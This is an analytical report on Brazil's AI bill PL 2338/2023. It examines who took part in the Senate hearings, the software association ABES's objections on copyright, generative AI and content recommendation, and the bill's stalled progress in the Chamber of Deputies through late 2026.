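When the jurists met to vote on their final report, the member presiding said that the text reflected the consensus, or at least the average, of the opinions they had collected, according to Senado Federal. That average depended on who had taken part, which García and Venturini, of the Latin American digital-rights organisation Derechos Digitales, studied using the Senate's lists of speakers and written contributions. They assigned each speaker to a sector based on the affiliation the Senate published, and used the Senate staff's categories for the written contributions. They separated companies from business associations because an association may be non-profit and still represent companies.

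| Sector | Public hearings | Written contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 26 (41%) | 13 (12%) |
| Companies | 12 (19%) | 5 (5%) |
| Business associations | 7 (11%) | 32 (30%) |
| Civil society | 13 (21%) | 19 (18%) |
| Government | 5 (8%) | 6 (6%) |
| Individuals | none | 30 (29%) |

The totals, 63 and 105, are higher than the 61 speakers and 103 contributions because García and Venturini counted people with two affiliations twice.

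The commission chose the speakers for its hearings and favoured academics, most of them lawyers. Anyone could send a written contribution, and business associations were the largest group that did. García and Venturini attribute this to the money and staff that associations can devote to such work. Their explanation is plausible, but they had no data on resources. They found no written contributions from trade unions or other workers' groups, with the possible exception of an association of Black women jurists. In their geographical count of the hearings, institutions from São Paulo accounted for 20 of the 50 Brazilian entries, and those from Brasília and Rio de Janeiro for ten each.

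Counting speakers by affiliation can hide their other interests. The Senate's programme lists Gutierrez under camara-e.net and does not mention that he worked for Kyndryl, a multinational technology company. The count also does not measure influence, since one persuasive speaker may matter more than several others. Venturini has a stake in the subject, because she spoke at the hearings herself, on bias and discrimination, and her organisation campaigns for wider participation. However, the Senate's lists are public, so anyone can check the count.

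García and Venturini did not study race or gender because the Senate had not published the data. Civil society groups had criticised the commission for having no Black or Indigenous jurists. According to Ação Educativa's *A importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), the wider range of guests at the hearings partly solved this problem.

The private sector had a similar share of the speakers when the Chamber of Deputies held its own AI hearings three years later. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) put it at 33.1% from the second hearing onwards, compared with 30% at the jurists' commission. Civil society's share was also almost unchanged, at 21.6%, while the government's rose from 8% to 27.7%. The technical and scientific community had 15%, far below the 41% that academics had in 2022, although the two studies may have defined that category differently.

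## ABES and the AI bill PL 2338/2023

When the Senate voted on an AI law in December 2024, Gutierrez was vice-president of ABES, which wanted substantial changes to the bill.

### From the jurists' draft to the Senate vote

In May 2023, Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the bill that grew out of the jurists' draft, according to the Câmara dos Deputados outline *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*. A temporary Senate committee on AI, the CTIA, worked on the bill. The rapporteur was Eduardo Gomes, the senator who had requested the June 2022 hearing on data protection.

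The bill defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers, from the data it receives, how to generate results such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition is more concrete than the one in PL 21/2020, which Raquel Lima Saraiva called too vague, but it is still broad, because much ordinary statistical software also infers results from data.

ABES chose Marcelo Almeida, its director of institutional and government relations, for the committee's hearing on how to define and classify high-risk AI. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 17ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024), the agenda for 1 July 2024, lists Almeida's attendance as confirmed but does not show whether he spoke. Gutierrez had made risk classification a main theme of his testimony two years earlier.

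Gomes issued a version of the bill three days after that hearing, and the committee kept taking evidence. It scheduled a meeting on self-regulation and good practice for 4 September, according to Senado Federal's *Pauta da 22ª Reunião* (2024). In late November Gomes presented a new version, and the committee planned to vote on it on 3 December. Brasil de Fato reported that the bill faced resistance from the national industry confederation, CNI, and from Google and Meta.

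The committee took up the text on 5 December, according to the Senate's shorthand record, and the full Senate passed the bill five days later. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* shows that amendment numbers had reached at least 244 by then. On the day of the vote, President Lula's Workers' Party and the conservative Progressistas each asked for a separate vote on an amendment.

### ABES's position paper of 2 December 2024

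ABES (2024) published its position the day before the planned committee vote. The paper names no author. As vice-president, Gutierrez may have helped write or approve it, but the paper is evidence only of the association's position.

ABES acknowledged the work behind the bill and said the November text improved on the July one, without naming any improvements. It argued that structural problems remained and that the committee should not vote yet. It wanted the law to cover only AI systems of high or excessive risk and general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. This fits Gutierrez's view in 2022 that rules for extreme cases should not hold back ordinary uses.

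ABES complained that the committee had scheduled the vote only three business days after receiving a heavily revised text. Committee members knew the subject from months of hearings, but the complaint was reasonable for the new provisions, including one that would have made AI developers pay for works they had already used.

Supporters had said that the Chamber could correct the bill's problems later. ABES replied that nobody could guarantee this, and that each house should pass the text it considered best. Brazil's legislative procedure strengthens ABES's argument, because a bill that began in the Senate returns there if the Chamber amends it, and the Senate can reject the changes.

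ABES's evidence from Europe is weaker. ABES called the bill more prescriptive and restrictive than the European Union's AI Act. It wrote that 60% of European companies saw regulation as an obstacle to investment and competitiveness, and that 55% of small and medium-sized companies considered it their biggest challenge. These figures concern regulation in general and cannot measure the effect of the AI Act, which had entered into force only four months earlier and whose main duties did not yet apply.

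The paper's specific requests were as follows:

| Provision | November text, as ABES described it | ABES's request |
|---|---|---|
| Article 62 | Developers must identify each item of content used in training | Remove the duty |
| Article 63 | No data mining for commercial purposes | Allow it |
| Articles 64 and 65 | Developers must pay rights holders, including for past use | Remove the payments |
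| Articles 29 and 30 | Extra duties for generative AI | Apply them only to high-risk applications |
| Definition of systemic risk | Negative effects from a general-purpose, generative system with significant impact on fundamental rights | Use international definitions, such as a threshold of computing power |
| Article 14, item XIII | Recommending and distributing online content is high-risk | Delete the item |
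| Article 15 | Regulators develop the high-risk list | Delete the article, or require a specific law before content recommendation can join the list |
| Articles 31 and 42 | References to information integrity, freedom of expression, access to information and democratic pluralism | Remove the references |
| Articles 14 to 16 | High-risk "systems" | High-risk "uses" |

### Copyright and data centres

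Copyright was ABES's first and longest objection. Developers train AI models on large collections of text, images and other material, much of it under copyright. ABES argued that the bill would make such training impractical in Brazil. It preferred to move copyright entirely to another bill and proposed changes to articles 62 to 65 as a fallback.

ABES expected the damage to spread from companies that train models to start-ups that build on them, in fields such as finance, health and farming, and then to public services. It also expected models trained without Brazilian material to represent the country poorly. The association therefore wanted Brazil to treat model training as an activity of national interest.

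ABES contrasted Brazil with Japan, Singapore, Israel and the United States, which it said gave developers legal certainty through flexible copyright rules. The American example is doubtful, because courts there were still hearing disputes over whether training on protected works was lawful. The comparison with Europe is better founded, because European Union law allows commercial data mining unless the rights holder has opted out, and a general ban would be stricter.

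ABES gave little attention to the case for payment in the paper. It described cultural works and knowledge produced in Brazil as an input that developers needed in abundance, and did not discuss what writers, musicians or news publishers might lose if companies used their work for free. It called the payments financially impractical but did not estimate their cost.

ABES also linked copyright to data centres. The bill excluded services that only store or transport data for AI systems, which should have helped data centre operators. ABES thought the exclusion would achieve little if the copyright rules stopped developers from training models in Brazil, because demand for those services would fall. Demand would probably fall to some extent, but data centres can also run models trained abroad. ABES expected this work to shrink too, but again gave no figures.

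ABES also joined 12 other business bodies in a letter to the Senate about the copyright rules. The letter, Brasscom's *Por regras equilibradas de direitos autorais e pela competitividade do Brasil* (2024), is dated 3 December and is addressed to the committee's members.

They did not get the subject removed from the bill. In November 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) still described the bill as requiring AI developers to pay rights holders.

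### Generative AI and online content

ABES objected that articles 29 and 30 of the bill treated all generative AI systems as potentially high-risk, whatever people used them for, and that the cost of compliance would fall hardest on smaller companies. A program that drafts product descriptions is less dangerous than one that advises doctors, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every use, and some of the model's faults will affect all uses. If the law applied only when someone used a model for a high-risk purpose, that user could be responsible for problems that only the developer can fix.

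ABES suggested setting the threshold for systemic risk at 10^26 computing operations used to train a model, a figure from a United States executive order on AI. A number is easier to apply than a broad phrase about fundamental rights. But the American order used it to decide which developers had to report to the government, and the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk at a tenth of that amount. The threshold also conflicts with ABES's principle that the law should regulate the uses of AI and not the technology, because training compute is a property of the model.

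The third objection concerned freedom of expression. Item XIII of article 14 classed systems that select and recommend online content, such as social media feeds, as high-risk. ABES warned that this would give bodies chosen by the executive branch wide powers to regulate and punish internet platforms. The concern is serious because a government could use vague powers over recommendation to favour some opinions. But ABES cited no article that would let officials order a post removed. The change would also have mattered more to large platforms than to the small companies that make up most of ABES's membership.

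ABES got at least part of what it wanted here, because senators took content recommendation off the high-risk list before the final vote.

### Systems, uses and the design of 2022

ABES's last objection was that the bill regulated AI systems instead of their uses. It compared this to restricting the development of potentially harmful chemical compounds without considering their medical value. Fernando Filgueiras had made a similar point in 2022, using a screwdriver as his example. The chemical comparison supports ABES's case less than it seems to, since governments often restrict dangerous substances directly, with exceptions for medicine.

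ABES's proposed change to article 14 was also small. It added the word "use" to a sentence that already referred to the "purposes and contexts of use" of AI systems, so the November text was closer to ABES's principle than the objection implied. The added word might still have shifted duties from the company that develops a system to the one that uses it, but ABES did not say whether it intended this.

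Under Articles 14 to 16 of the November text, Congress itself would list high-risk purposes and contexts, an approach Gutierrez had advised against in favor of ex post risk classification. But the text left much of the detail to the SIA, a national system of AI regulation and governance that the bill would create. The SIA would develop the list and could add new applications after public participation and an analysis of the likely impact.

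Under the resulting compromise, companies would know from the law which areas counted as high-risk, and regulators could still adapt the classification to new technology. Nelson Rosenvald had proposed something similar at the 2022 hearings, a list that could change over time.

ABES's position on article 15 is hard to reconcile with Gutierrez's design, because the article gave regulators the kind of role he had recommended. In its section on freedom of expression, ABES asked the Senate to delete the whole article or else require a specific law for content recommendation. In its section on uses, it asked only for new wording. These requests are consistent only if the new wording was a fallback, and ABES did not present it as one. Companies may welcome flexible regulators when they expect lighter duties but prefer a fixed law when they fear heavier ones.

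### Support for the Senate text

Data Privacy Brasil took the opposite side in its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial*, published on 3 December 2024. It backed Gomes's text as an attempt to balance innovation with fundamental rights while keeping a risk-based approach, and called the lobbying by powerful parts of industry extremely worrying.

Data Privacy Brasil did not think the text was ideal, and regretted setbacks for workers' rights and for the protection against automation that Brazil's constitution promises them. ABES thought its own side had given up too much, because it considered the text stricter than Europe's. Both could be right, since the bill could be strict on copyright and weak on employment.

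### Digital sovereignty

ABES announced Gutierrez's election as president in March 2025 under the heading of innovation and digital sovereignty. People use "digital sovereignty" to mean a country's control over the technology, data and infrastructure it depends on. Some think this requires domestic suppliers, while others think it is enough for the country to be able to develop its own technology and choose freely among suppliers.

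Gutierrez's programme belongs to the second group. The phrase comes from ABES's text, not the words it attributed to him. He spoke of a "pragmatic and strategic regulatory and geopolitical positioning" that would value national technology and keep the market open to foreign technology. He also said Brazil could become one of the world's largest powers in information technology, and promised to work with the government and partner associations on public policy.

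An open market rules out some of the most direct ways to help Brazilian companies, such as reserving government contracts for them, but still allows training, research funding and cheaper computing. The announcement does not specify which measures Gutierrez preferred, or what he would do if a policy helped small Brazilian developers but hurt the multinationals that also belong to ABES.

ABES had made a similar argument about sovereignty in the December 2024 paper, saying that Brazil could not be competitive in its sovereignty if its models lacked access to Brazilian data. The paper treats restrictive domestic law as the main threat to sovereignty and hardly mentions dependence on foreign companies. This argument suits ABES, which has both Brazilian and foreign members.

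The announcement does not mention PL 2338/2023 or AI risk, so it does not show whether Gutierrez still favoured ex post classification. His general preference for predictable rules and openness to foreign suppliers had not changed.

### The bill in the Chamber

After the Senate approved the bill, it went to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee held hearings in 2025. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, analysed the Senate text for companies and reminded them that it could still change.

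In June 2026 the committee's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that progress depended on talks with the Senate, Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. A prior agreement would reduce the risk of the Senate undoing the Chamber's changes.

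Ribeiro also separated data-centre incentives from the AI bill's copyright rules, which ABES had linked. He wanted Congress to prioritise a bill encouraging investment in data centres but refused to put the incentives in the AI bill, according to Sobreira (2026), in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*. Data-centre companies could therefore gain tax or other advantages without any change to the copyright rules. If ABES was right that those rules would reduce demand, incentives alone would not solve the problem.

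In July, Congress put off the vote until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) pointed out that companies would meanwhile have no general AI law to follow, only the electoral court's strict rules for the campaign. The delay gave ABES the time for debate it had requested in 2024, but it also delayed the legal certainty that Gutierrez had given as a reason for having a law.

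The bill had 37 other proposals attached to it by 1 October, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). As of 19 November, the Chamber had still not voted on it, and Lula's government had made it a priority for the end of the year, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (2026).

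On 2 December, Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess, which was due to begin on the 23rd. *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano* (Grandi, 2026) lists the 2027 budget among the main priorities. The Chamber agreed the same day to fast-track a proposal on taxing data-centre services. If deputies do not vote on the AI bill before the recess, it will probably go to the new Chamber, which takes office on 1 February 2027.
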